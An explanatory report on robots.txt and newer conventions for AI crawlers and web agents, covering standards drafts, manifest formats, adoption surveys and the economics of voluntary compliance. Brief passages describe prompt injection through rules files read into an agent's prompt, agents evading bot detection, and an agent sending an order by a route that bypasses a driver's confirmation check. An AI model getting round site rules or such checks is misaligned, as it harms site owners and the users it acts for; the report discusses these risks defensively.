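# Can Voluntary Machine-Readable Conventions Govern Autonomous AI Agents?

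## How robots.txt works and how agents differ from crawlers

robots.txt is a plain text file at the root of a website that states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Its main readers are crawlers, programs that fetch many pages automatically, for instance to build a search index or to collect training text for an AI model. A well-behaved crawler reads the file first and keeps away from the pages it lists. Nothing compels it to. The file is a convention: a published rule that parties follow by choice, with no built-in means of enforcement. Website owners have relied on it since 1994.

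Crawlers mostly just read websites. AI companies now also offer web agents, AI systems that choose and carry out several steps on websites to complete a user's task, such as filling in a form, posting a comment or buying a train ticket. Site owners want to tell agents what they may do, and the simplest way is to add another text file or a few more lines to robots.txt. Whether that can work depends on whether such rules constrain what agents do, whether anyone can check that an agent obeyed, and what requires law because a voluntary file can't provide it.

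### Where the file came from

In 1993 and 1994, crawlers, then called robots, caused problems for the servers they visited. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) reports that some swamped servers with rapid-fire requests, retrieved the same files repeatedly, crawled very deep trees of generated pages, or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote.

Martijn Koster, who worked at the British software company Nexor and ran a website, proposed the remedy. Sources differ on the date. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining robots.txt*, gives February 1994, while Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, a mailing-list message from that July, mentions a version he had posted "last year". Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, explained that he deliberately kept the design simple, ruling out special network protocols and any change to clients or servers.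 The remaining option was a formatted file at a known address, which any server could host and which gave a robot the site's whole policy in a single download.

On June 30, 1994, the majority of robot authors on a dedicated mailing list agreed to robots.txt. Within days, Koster could report that most robots already used it or that their authors had promised to support it soon. No standards body backed it. The agreed text described the file as "not enforced by anybody" and as a facility that robot authors offered the rest of the web. Most people who wrote robots could fit on one mailing list, which is presumably a large part of why the convention spread so fast.

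A formal standard took another 28 years. In 1996 Koster wrote a more rigorous specification, *RFC, draft 1*, which added an "Allow" line to the original "Disallow". The draft was due to expire in June 1997 and never became an official standard, but search engines used robots.txt anyway. When Google published *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* in 2019, about half a billion websites relied on robots.txt, and developers had been interpreting the gaps in its rules somewhat differently for 25 years. Google, working with Koster and others, submitted a new draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the group that sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF published the result in September 2022 as RFC 9309, whose formal name for the rules is the Robots Exclusion Protocol.

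*RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, kept the 1994 rules and specified what they had left open: how to choose between conflicting lines, what to do when the file fails to load, how long a crawler may keep an old copy, and how much of a very long file it must read (at least 500 kibibytes). It gave the file no more force than before, stating near the start, "These rules are not a form of access authorization."

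### One file, line by line

Suppose a shop publishes this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Disallow: /photos/
Allow: /photos/press/
Crawl-delay: 10

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /photos/
```

Each "User-agent" line opens a group of rules and names the crawler that should follow them. The asterisk covers every crawler that has no group of its own. GPTBot is the crawler that OpenAI uses to gather training material. A crawler searches the file for its own name, ignoring case, and that name should also appear in its user-agent string, the label a program sends with every web request. The crawler, not the shop's server, works out which group applies, so the file cannot stop a program that gives a false name or never reads it.

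No group names the imaginary crawler PhotoFinder, so the first group applies to it. PhotoFinder may fetch /about, which matches none of the rules, but should not fetch /photos/cat.jpg, which begins with the disallowed path /photos/. The address /photos/press/logo.png begins with both /photos/ and /photos/press/. The longest match takes precedence, and the "Allow" path has 14 characters while the "Disallow" path has 8, so PhotoFinder may fetch the logo. The order of the lines makes no difference. If the two paths were identical, "Allow" would take precedence. The 1994 format had "Disallow" but not "Allow", so it offered no simple way to make an exception for the press folder.

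GPTBot follows only the second group. It should not fetch any photos, including press pictures, but it may fetch the checkout pages, because the /checkout/ rule is in a group that no longer applies to it. The shop probably did not intend that. To keep GPTBot out entirely, the shop would write "Disallow: /", since every path begins with a slash.

The "Crawl-delay" line asks crawlers to pause between requests. It is not in the standard, but crawlers may read extra lines. Rijo notes that Google ignores it and that Bing has documented support for it since 2009. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also supports it and calls it "non-standard". Its absence from the standard is odd, because rapid-fire requests were the first complaint listed in 1994.

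Koster and colleagues distinguish two cases in which robots.txt fails to load. If the server returns an error code in the 400s, such as "404 Not Found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. This includes "403 Forbidden", so the standard treats a site that blocks access to its robots.txt as having no rules. If the server returns an error code in the 500s, which means the server itself is failing, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. After a long outage (the standard suggests 30 days), it may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. When the file is reachable, a crawler should not rely on a copy for more than 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to take effect.

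### Four kinds of visitor

The robots.txt standard is written for crawlers, which it defines as automated clients, giving search engines as the example. Its example of an ordinary client is a browser, which displays a page. Since then, AI products have appeared that fall between the two. For each of them, it matters who decides to make a request and whether the software has a natural point at which to check robots.txt.

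A **training crawler**, such as GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, gathers text for training AI models. The operator, the company or person who runs the program, starts it, but nobody asks for any particular page. The software works through a long list of addresses and adds new links as it finds them. Checking robots.txt fits easily into that loop. The program downloads the file once per site, keeps it for a day and tests each address against it before fetching the page, so one small file may cover thousands of pages.

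A **search crawler** such as Googlebot builds an index that directs people to the sites in it. As with a training crawler, the operator's software decides what to fetch, so checking robots.txt first is a natural step. Google says its common crawlers always respect robots.txt on automatic crawls. OpenAI says it may use the results of one crawl for both search and training if a site allows both its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and its training crawler, GPTBot. Search and training differ in how the operator uses the page and in what the site gets in return.

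A **user-triggered fetcher** fetches a page because a person has just asked an AI product something. Users of Google's NotebookLM supply the addresses themselves, whereas ChatGPT may find a page itself to answer a question. The software could check robots.txt, but this is less natural than it is for a crawler, because it may require an extra download for a single page and the operator can argue that the same person could have opened the page in a browser without permission from robots.txt. Google says its fetchers generally ignore the file because a user asked for the page, while Anthropic lets sites block its fetcher, Claude-User, with an ordinary "Disallow" line.

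With a **web agent**, the user sets a goal and the AI system chooses each step based on what the last page showed. Someone who asks for a cheap printer may never have heard of the shop where the agent ends up. Google classifies Google-Agent, which can "navigate the web and perform actions upon user request", as a user-triggered fetcher. That seems to stretch the category, since it then covers both a purchase with a dozen steps and the link preview in a chat message.

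The software also makes a robots.txt check less likely. *FP-Agent* (2026) says that web agents use real browsers and perform tasks that people typically do, and *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) says that developers build them by modifying existing browsers. Browsers were designed for people and do not consult robots.txt, so the check is absent unless someone adds it. The operator can write code that tests every address against robots.txt before the browser opens it. Or the AI model can read the file like any other page and decide to comply, but the result may then depend on the model's training, its instructions and how the user worded the task.

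Suppose a buying agent does check robots.txt and finds "Disallow: /checkout/". The shop presumably added this line because crawlers have no reason to visit the checkout, but the agent has to go there to buy anything. If it obeys the line, the shop loses a sale it would have liked to make, and if it assumes the line isn't meant for buyers, it is guessing at the owner's wishes. The owner can't use robots.txt to allow payment but forbid opening an account. The voting scripts of 1994 posed a smaller version of the same problem, because the harm came from an action and robots.txt could only restrict a path.

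### Access rules and use preferences

Everything in the shop's file is an access rule, which states which pages a visitor may fetch or, in newer formats, which actions it may take. A use preference states what anyone may do with the content after fetching it, such as training an AI model on it. The 2022 standard contains no use preferences. In October, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) covered a video in which Google repeated this point, saying that robots.txt governs crawling, not what happens to the content later.

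Site owners who object to AI training have had to express that objection through rules about crawling. They disallow GPTBot, and OpenAI interprets this to mean that it should not train on the site's content. This approach depends on the crawler having only one purpose and belonging to the company that trains the model, and often neither condition holds. In *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, an account of a 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies, Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) observe that many search companies also train models and that many models are trained on pages crawled by a third party. A publisher who blocks a crawler to prevent one use of its pages also loses any other uses that crawler serves.

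*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), an IETF draft, separates permission to fetch a page from preferences about how its content is used. It proposes a new kind of line for robots.txt, so that "Allow: /" followed by "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" would mean that a crawler may fetch everything but the owner prefers that nobody train on any of it. The "Allow" and "Disallow" lines determine which pages a crawler may fetch, and the new line applies only to those pages. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reported in November 2026 that four large AI companies had said they would honor a shared training opt-out of roughly this kind.

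The two also differ in timing. Under the draft, the preference that applies is the one in the copy of robots.txt that is current when the crawler fetches the page, so an owner who later changes the preference cannot apply it to copies already taken. A site can see a fetch in its server logs, but it cannot see training, which happens later on the operator's machines. Nottingham and Krishnan write that workshop participants most often cited the lack of any means of monitoring compliance as a cause of distrust. Access rules matter more for an agent that buys or posts, because the site's first concern is what the agent does while it is there.

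### Requests and technical barriers

A "Disallow" line in robots.txt is a request that crawlers not fetch a page. If a crawler ignores it and asks for the page, an ordinary server sends the page as it would to anyone. A technical barrier stops visitors unless they meet some condition, such as logging in, paying, or passing a test meant to tell people from programs. Nottingham and Krishnan make the same distinction between declarative mechanisms, which include robots.txt and a site's terms of service, and active ones, such as paywalls and the blocking of particular crawlers.

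Koster and colleagues direct anyone who needs real control over access to a barrier such as HTTP authentication, which requires credentials before the server sends a page. They also warn that robots.txt is public, so a "Disallow" line for a private folder reveals the folder's location to anyone who reads the file.

Barriers also depend on good behavior, some more than others. A site that blocks visitors by user-agent string stops only programs that identify themselves truthfully. Anthropic promises that its crawlers will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to screen out programs. A login that keeps out a crawler may admit an agent because, as *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* points out, such agents can reach the passwords and accounts stored in their user's browser. When *FP-Agent* tested seven agents against the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic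 for websites, Cloudflare recognized only one. A detector that analyzed typing, scrolling and mouse movements caught all seven, but a site that relies on weaker checks can set rules only for agents that identify themselves.

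## Conventions written for AI training and for agents

Robots.txt covers only fetching, so a shop can't use it to tell agents that they may browse freely but should check with a person before they buy. Over the past few years, engineers, researchers and companies have proposed several additions and alternatives to the file. Their specifications show which wishes an owner can put into a form that a program can act on, though they reveal little about how agents behave.

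"Machine readable" is a loose term, and *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) breaks it into five properties. A statement is parseable if every program that follows the grammar recovers the same structure from it, and interpretable if a published definition fixes what each term means. It is discoverable if a program can find it from the page's address alone, and actionable if it settles the decision the program faces. It is verifiable if the program can establish who made it and that nobody has altered it. Vaughan works for the Common Crawl Foundation, whose public web archive is a major source of AI training data.

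If a site pastes its terms of service into JSON, a common data format, any program can parse the file but gets only one long string of legal English. The rule "Use must be fair" has a different defect, since no program can check fairness. According to Vaughan, robots.txt is discoverable, parseable and, within its small vocabulary, interpretable. It is not verifiable, except in the weak sense that only someone who controls a site can put a file at its root.

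### Preferences about use

The IETF's AI Preferences working group has split its work into two drafts. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the terms, and a draft by Illyes and Thomson defines how to attach them to content. The August version of the vocabulary has two categories. "train-ai" means using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. "search" means using it in an application that mainly selects pages and directs people to them. Search results must link to the original, and summaries don't count as search. For each category the owner can write "y" or "n". If the owner writes nothing, the preference is "unknown", and recipients decide how to treat it.

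An AI answer based on a page the software has just fetched fits neither category, because it changes no model parameters and it summarizes the page. This is a large gap because the sole purpose of a user-triggered fetcher is to answer questions this way. Minutes of the IETF group's March 2026 meeting record that members had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary. By the end of October, the latest draft distinguished three uses: training, AI answers and search, according to the Japanese site AI観測ラボ in *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026).

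An owner can attach a preference in a header that the server sends with each page, or in robots.txt. Under the draft by Illyes and Thomson, a shop that is happy for developers to train on its product manuals, but on nothing else, could write:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Usage: /manuals/ train-ai=y
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Disallow: /reviews/
```

A crawler may fetch /manuals/printer, and training on it is fine. It may also fetch /about, but the owner prefers that nobody train on that page. The blocked reviews have no use preference, so the owner can't use this file to object to training on copies that reach a developer some other way. In a tie, "Allow" takes precedence over "Disallow", but when two use preferences conflict, the more restrictive one applies. The labels must be in lowercase, and a capital letter in one of them turns the whole statement into "unknown".

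Keller and Thomson leave recipients free to follow a preference or not, and they state that "Preferences are not a security mechanism." Their August text also carries a notice that it does not reflect the group's consensus. The group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to its IETF page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, and both documents were still drafts at the end of October.

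The shared opt-out that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will honor comes from a different text, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. In it, Kelley, who works at Anthropic, proposes that site owners write an ordinary robots.txt group, with no new kind of line, but name a purpose such as AI training in the "User-agent" line instead of a crawler. A "Disallow" line in that group would presumably mean "don't train on this" and leave fetching alone. The four companies announced their plans in late October, as Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and aims to implement it "in the coming months".

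Companies may interpret the signal differently. At Google it will also cover grounding, the use of web pages to support Gemini's answers (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). If one company reads the signal as "no training" and another as "no training and no answers", it is parseable but only partly interpretable. Old signals can also expire. Rijo reports that sites relying on Microsoft's NoArchive or NoCache settings will lose their AI opt-out at Microsoft on March 1, 2027 unless they switch.

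Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in 2025. To opt out of AI training, a site adds a line such as "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" to robots.txt. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) measured how often sites use this and other opt-outs by crawling the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded, about 3.4 million reachable sites. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Content Signals made up 81% of the Czech opt-outs and 75% of the Slovak ones, while lines naming particular crawlers were the most common kind in the other three countries.

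Those Czech and Slovak numbers are weak evidence of what owners want. Lawenda traced 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones to defaults set by a platform or hosting company. When a vendor switched its opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had one, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. A company that downloads the file can't easily tell an owner's decision from a vendor's default, and Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server.

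Really Simple Licensing, which the nonprofit RSL Collective introduced in 2025, is meant to express more than yes or no. According to BestHub's *Why the Humble robots.txt Is Facing an Existential Crisis*, an owner can allow search, refuse training and attach conditions to other uses. This addresses Chowdhury's complaint in *terms.txt* (2026) that people are trying to use a preference signal as a licensing system. Conditions are harder to automate than refusals, though. A crawler can obey a refusal by skipping the page, but a condition on summaries, such as crediting the source, has to reach the separate program that writes the answer, perhaps months after the crawl.

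### agent-permissions.json

Online shops care what an agent does at checkout, which preferences about content don't cover. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a manifest file, agent-permissions.json, where a site can state rules for agents' actions. They suspect that many agents would follow such rules, and that sites now block agents wholesale partly because they have no way to state them. With a manifest, a site could block only the agents that break its rules.

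The file is at a fixed address, /.well-known/agent-permissions.json, but a page can link to another file that overrides it for that page. The format has two mandatory fields, "metadata" (version, date and author) and "resource_rules", and two other fields, "action_guidelines" and "api".

A resource rule combines a verb, a selector and a true-or-false value for "allowed". Verbs include read_content, click_element and submit_form. The selector is a CSS selector, the notation web designers use to pick out parts of a page. For example, "#post" selects the element whose identifier is "post". A rule can also carry modifiers, such as a rate limit, a restriction to certain hours of the day, or "human_in_the_loop", which requires a person's confirmation. In one of Marro and colleagues' examples, an agent may click the "Post" button at most ten times an hour, and in another, it must ask a person before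 following any link.

Action guidelines are English sentences under a heading such as MUST or MUST NOT, with optional exceptions. One example requires agents to add "_bot" to the username when they create an account, and another bars them from sending direct messages to anyone but the site's administrators. These rules concern conduct that doesn't correspond to any single button. The "api" field lists interfaces built for programs, which agents should prefer to clicking through pages.

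When an agent visits a site that has such a file, its software downloads the manifest, checks that the format is valid and keeps a copy. If the AI model decides to click something, it passes that decision to a browser driver, the program that carries out clicks and keystrokes. The driver first looks for a matching resource rule and blocks the click if the rule forbids it. The software handles the guidelines differently, adding them to the model's prompt, where the model considers them along with everything else.

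Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library that does this, and a tool that crawls a site and generates a manifest from instructions such as "don't let agents register an account". Both show that the format is workable, but the team did not test how often agents would comply.

Their case for adopting the manifest rests on incentives. Shops, booking services and document archives gain from well-behaved agents, while sites that depend on advertising lose money even when an agent follows every rule. Developers would support the manifest to avoid blocks and CAPTCHAs, and once popular libraries check it by default, ignoring it would take extra effort. This is plausible, but it requires sites to distinguish compliant agents from others and treat them better. Signed requests, which let an agent prove its identity, are one proposal for telling agents apart.

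### A purchase that a person has to confirm

Take a shop that lets agents read its pages and search its catalog but wants a person to confirm each purchase. The closest it can get in robots.txt is this:

```
User-agent: AgentBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /checkout/
# Agents may buy if a person confirms each purchase.
```

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) suggested "AgentBot" as a shared name for agents, mainly so that sites could direct them to a section built for them. The name works only for agents whose developers have agreed to follow rules addressed to it. Suppose a shop wants agents to buy only after a person has confirmed. Its robots.txt file can let AgentBot read and search but disallow the checkout, which stops these agents from buying anything, even with confirmation. If the shop deletes the "Disallow" line, they can buy without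 asking. The shop can state its condition only in a comment, which robots.txt parsers discard.

A manifest, with the metadata shortened, can express more:

```
{
  "metadata": { "schema_version": "1.0" },
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#search", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#order", "allowed": true,
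      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST",
      "description": "Show the person the total price before asking." }
  ]
}
```

When the agent tries to submit the order form, a compliant driver stops and asks the user. The shop wanted this to happen before any purchase, but the rule applies only to that form. If a redesign renames the form or adds a one-click "Buy now" button elsewhere, the rule won't cover those purchases until the shop updates the file. "human_in_the_loop" is also only true or false, so it doesn't settle whether a user who said "buy the cheapest one, don't ask me again" has already confirmed.

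The price guideline fills one gap with a plain-English instruction, which the model then has to follow. At many shops the model couldn't do so, at least not before the checkout. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, assessed 330 online merchants with a scanner that opened no carts or checkouts, and could determine the full price at only 18. The shop may also be unable to tell from the order that reaches its server whether anyone confirmed it.

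### agents.txt and ai.txt

*AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) instead has sites list what agents can do. Cardillo submitted the draft to the IETF in June as an individual, and it expires on December 14, 2026. Each entry names a capability, the address where an agent can use it, the protocol, any login it requires and a suggested rate limit. In Cardillo's example, a shop offers "product-search" to all agents at 60 requests a minute, and "store-assistant", which covers everything else in the store, to agents with an access token.

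Agents.txt is more restrictive than robots.txt by default. Crawlers may visit any path that no rule in robots.txt mentions, but if a site declares no access rules in agents.txt, agents may use only the addresses in its list of capabilities.

The format has no field for a person's confirmation, and the shop can't usefully invent one because programs must ignore fields they don't recognize. The shop could list search and leave out ordering, or it could offer ordering through an address whose server holds each order until the customer approves it, say by clicking a link in an email. The second option would work even against an agent that ignores the file, because the shop's own server does the checking. Cardillo requires server-side checks like this for every limit in the file, which "is not a trust boundary". The convention then only tells agents where to send orders, and a technical barrier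 enforces the limit.

In *ai.txt*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a language that looks like robots.txt but sets rules for what an AI system does with parts of a page. An owner names an agent, a path and an element, then disallows any of 14 actions, including Train, Summarize, Translate and Cite. A "Guide" line permits an action with instructions attached, such as keeping the first line of each paragraph in a summary. To choose the actions, the team asked language models for suggestions and collected verbs from 3,592 web pages describing tools for AI agents. The list doesn't include clicking, ordering or paying, so a shop could forbid an agent from summarizing a product review but couldn't forbid it from buying the product.

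Song and colleagues describe two ways to apply a rule. A developer can convert the file to XML, a structured format, and have the agent's program check it before calling, for example, its summarizing function. This is strict, but it works only if summarizing is a separate function. A model that condenses a page while answering a question never calls such a function, so the check is never triggered. The developer can instead have a model extract the rules from the file and put them in the agent's prompt. The team reports high compliance from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with "minimal observed violations", but gives no compliance rate or number of trials. They call the results preliminary and leave adversarial prompts and ambiguous instructions for later work, so the results are weak evidence for relying on prompts today.

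Two other formats are also called ai.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes one from the company Spawning, which states whether AI developers may train on a site's media. Software reads the file when it downloads the media, so an owner can change a preference about items that a dataset already lists. The IETF's drafts do not allow this. Cardillo has drafted the other, for policies on AI use. A program that finds an ai.txt file must first work out which format it uses.

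### Where a rule can be applied

These files have no effect until some part of an agent's system applies them. Which part applies them matters because each has different information.

| Place | Information available there | A rule it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching tool | The address of the next page | Don't fetch /checkout/ |
| Surrounding software, such as a browser driver | The action the model has chosen and the element it affects | Ask a person before submitting the order form |
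| Prompt | Everything the model has in front of it, including the user's request | Show the total price before asking |
| Model training | The developer's examples, from before the visit | Look for a site's rules and follow them |

The developer has to apply a preference against AI training while assembling the training data, by leaving the page out, rather than in any of these places.

Code in the fetching tool or the browser driver returns the same answer every time it is given the same file and action, so an engineer can test it before release and expect the same results afterwards. A language model produces its next step from the rule, the user's request and the text of the page together, and a change in any of them can change the outcome. Training a model to respect site rules may make it more likely to comply, but does not guarantee that it will. Vaughan therefore does not count a statement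 as machine readable just because a model can read it, since a process that can give different answers to the same question does not determine an answer.

Reading rules into a prompt also creates a security problem. Whoever writes the file writes part of the prompt, so a hostile site can use the file to slip the agent malicious instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the manifest as untrusted input. This is sensible but awkward, because the model is supposed to follow the text as the site's policy while also treating it as a possible attack.

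Code can't apply every rule, however. No selector picks out an unsolicited message or the impersonation of an administrator, but a language model can usually recognize both. Marro and colleagues seem about right to have code enforce whatever an owner can tie to a button or a form and to leave the rest to the model. Code should enforce the confirmation of purchases, because a single lapse costs somebody money. But the check exists only if the agent's operator has installed it, and it covers only what passes through the driver. An agent that can write and run its own programs might send the order by another route.

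### What sites have published

The best-known of the new files, llms.txt, is a short guide in Markdown, a simple text format, that describes a site and links to versions of its pages that language models can read easily. It contains no rules, and Common Crawl says it "grants nothing and blocks nothing". Our shop could use it to point agents to its catalog and returns policy, but not to set terms for a purchase.

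Estimates of llms.txt adoption vary widely. Common Crawl cites one from the search-analytics firm Sistrix of under 0.005% of all websites, and one from its competitor Ahrefs of 28% of 137,210 domains. Ahrefs also found that nobody had requested 97% of those files. *What is actually inside llms.txt* describes Common Crawl's own test in July 2026, which tried 6.56 million addresses where llms.txt or a longer companion file would be. A file came back from 19.6% of them, but only 45.6% of those files contained text. The others were web pages, copies of robots.txt or other data, so counting successful downloads without opening them gives more than double the true number. Text files came back from about 9% of all attempts, but this isn't an adoption rate because Common Crawl deliberately included hosts that it knew had the companion file.

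*From robots.txt to ai.txt* (Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of these files, covering about four million domains. Lawenda notes that the domains came from the Tranco list, a ranking of popular sites, so small sites are probably underrepresented. The survey found that robots.txt was still the dominant way to signal permissions to crawlers, while AI-specific permission files were only emerging, mostly on technology-focused domains. Most directives shut AI systems out, and relatively few used finer, AI-specific controls. Neither Hoffmann and colleagues nor Lawenda reports counts for agent-permissions.json or agents.txt, the two formats that deal with what agents do on a site.

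Hoffmann and colleagues also checked whether the files on a site agree. robots.txt and ai.txt seldom conflicted, but some llms.txt files linked to pages that the same site's access rules blocked. An agent that reads both files on such a site is directed to a page it is also told not to access, and none of these formats provides a way to tell which instruction the owner meant.

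## Theory: when a voluntary rule is obeyed, and the test of privacy signals

Operators decide whether to follow a site's files, however clear those files are. People follow many rules that nobody enforces, and the best-known explanation is in the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls Lewis's account arguably still the received view in philosophy.

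### Coordination and conflict

Lewis studied coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and could do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition. A regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and has approximately the same preferences about who does what. Everyone must also prefer that all conform if at least all but one do, and there must be an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one did. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

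Americans drive on the right without police making them, because anyone who switched sides alone would risk a collision. Driving on the left would have worked just as well. robots.txt is a convention only in a looser sense. If obeying it also met Lewis's definition of a convention, it wouldn't need enforcement.

The file's address does meet the definition. Suppose site owners and crawler developers could have settled on either /robots.txt or /rules.txt, and assume for now that developers want to follow the owners' rules. The first number in each cell is the owner's payoff and the second is the developer's.

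| | Crawler checks /robots.txt | Crawler checks /rules.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Site uses /robots.txt | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Site uses /rules.txt | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Site owners and crawler operators don't care what the rules file is called, but if they choose different names, the crawler never finds the rules. Once most sites use /robots.txt, nobody gains by switching alone.

Developers may not want to follow the rules. Suppose two AI companies both find a "Disallow" line covering pages they would like to train on. If both obey, sites stay open to crawlers. If both ignore the line, they get the extra pages, but sites put up logins and blocks, which leaves both companies worse off than if they had obeyed. Each company does best if it ignores the line while the other obeys.

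| | B obeys | B ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A obeys | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A ignores the rule | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by ignoring the rule. The same is true for B, so both ignore it and each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get if both obeyed. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and nothing in Lewis's account would lead either of them to obey.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the economist Robert Sugden that a convention of reciprocity might emerge if the same parties play repeatedly, with each cooperating for as long as the other does. For a website, this would mean admitting crawlers that obeyed last time and blocking those that didn't. This works only if the site can recognize a returning crawler and the crawler's operator wants it to return.

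### From 1994 to AI training

In 1994, people who wrote robots had selfish reasons to read robots.txt. A line that kept a robot out of endless generated pages saved its author time and reduced the load on the owner's server. Authors presumably also worried that if robots kept swamping servers, owners would shut all of them out, so each author had an interest in how the others behaved. Most of them were on one mailing list, which made it easy to find out who had written a badly behaved robot.

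Obeying the file was never purely a coordination problem, though, because a robot that ignored it could collect more pages than one that obeyed, and rapid-fire requests saved the robot's author time while burdening the site. Authors also had a motive to use the file that was unrelated to coordination, since it helped them avoid traps whether or not anyone else used it.

Site owners shared more interests with search engines, which wanted pages while owners wanted visitors. AI training probably removed much of this shared interest. A company can train on a page without sending the site a visitor, and once it has a copy, it has less to lose if the site blocks it. A user-triggered fetcher that summarizes a page may even deprive the site of a visit it would otherwise have had.

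There is a good case that robots.txt has moved toward conflict for training and AI answers, but a weak one for search. For web agents, it depends on the site, because shops usually gain from agents' visits while sites funded by advertising don't.

The promise by four large AI companies to honor a shared training opt-out is hard to explain with this account, because companies in a simple Prisoner's Dilemma have no reason to make such a promise. The four may expect fewer blocks or lawsuits in return. But a promise about training is also easy to make while no outsider can check whether the company keeps it.

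### When obeying pays

An operator that cares only about money will obey a rule when

G < p × F + L

G is what the operator gains by ignoring the rule, p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty if detected, and L is the goodwill or future access the operator can expect to lose. The figures below are invented and are in dollars, per site for the two crawlers and per purchase for the agent, which runs on its user's own computer.

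| Operator | Gain (G) | Chance of detection (p) | Penalty (F) | Lost goodwill and access (L) | p × F + L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | $50 | 50% | $200 | $500 | $600 | Obeys |
| Training crawler | $500 | 50% | $200 | $100 | $200 | Ignores |
| Agent on a user's computer | $5 | 1% | $200 | $1 | $3 | Ignores |

The search engine would obey even with no penalty, because by breaking the rule it would gain $50 but could lose $500 worth of access to the site.

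Better detection alone would not make the training crawler obey the rule. If sites caught it every time, doubling its expected loss of access, ignoring the rule would cost it $400 and bring in $500. A $1,000 penalty would be enough to make it obey even at the original 50% chance of detection, because the expected cost would rise to $600.

The agent gains very little by ignoring the rule, but it is unlikely to be detected because it uses an ordinary browser and looks much like a customer. Raising the chance of detection from 1% to 3% would make obeying the better choice, even with the same penalty. If real incentives resemble these, compliance with rules for agents depends mostly on telling agents apart from people, while compliance with rules about training depends more on the size of the penalty.

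Real operators have motives that the condition leaves out. In 1994, the people who wrote web robots described robots.txt as a facility they offered the rest of the web, which suggests a motive other than avoiding penalties. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one goes against what others expect and want, and they respond with punishment, reproach or distrust. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that people could keep to a convention without thinking that anyone ought to. The difference matters when obeying robots.txt no longer benefits the operator. An engineer who thinks that crawlers ought to obey it may still keep the check, while one who merely found it convenient probably won't.

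Software defaults matter too, as they did for the site owners in Lawenda's survey. If a crawling library checks robots.txt by default, a developer has to deliberately switch the check off to ignore the file, and colleagues may notice. Web agents ignore the file unless a developer adds the check.

### P3P and Do Not Track

Web privacy is a natural comparison because engineers there have tried signals both with and without a law behind them. The signals run in the opposite direction, from users to the websites and advertising companies that collect data about them. But the recipient again gains by ignoring the stated preference, and the sender can't see what happens afterwards.

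The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, made the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) an official recommendation in 2002. Each site used a structured file to state what data it collected, why, and who received it, and the browser compared this with the user's preferences. Hils, Woods and Böhme (2021), in *Privacy Preference Signals*, put adoption at nearly 20,000 websites in 2010. Some sites deliberately misconfigured their files, and privacy advocates complained that P3P set no consequences for misreporting. Microsoft, the only browser maker to adopt it fully, dropped it in 2016.

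Do Not Track was much simpler. The browser added one line, "DNT: 1", to every request. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, every major browser adopted it after it was proposed in 2009, but no law ever required anyone to respect it. Hils and colleagues report that only nine companies publicly said they supported it. When Microsoft announced it would turn the signal on by default, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, withdrew from the W3C group that was writing the standard. The group closed in 2019 without finishing the standard.

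California's Do Not Track law only required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored it. The signal may even have harmed the people who used it. *There's no opting out of universal opt-outs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that so few people send the signal that it now helps trackers recognize their browsers.

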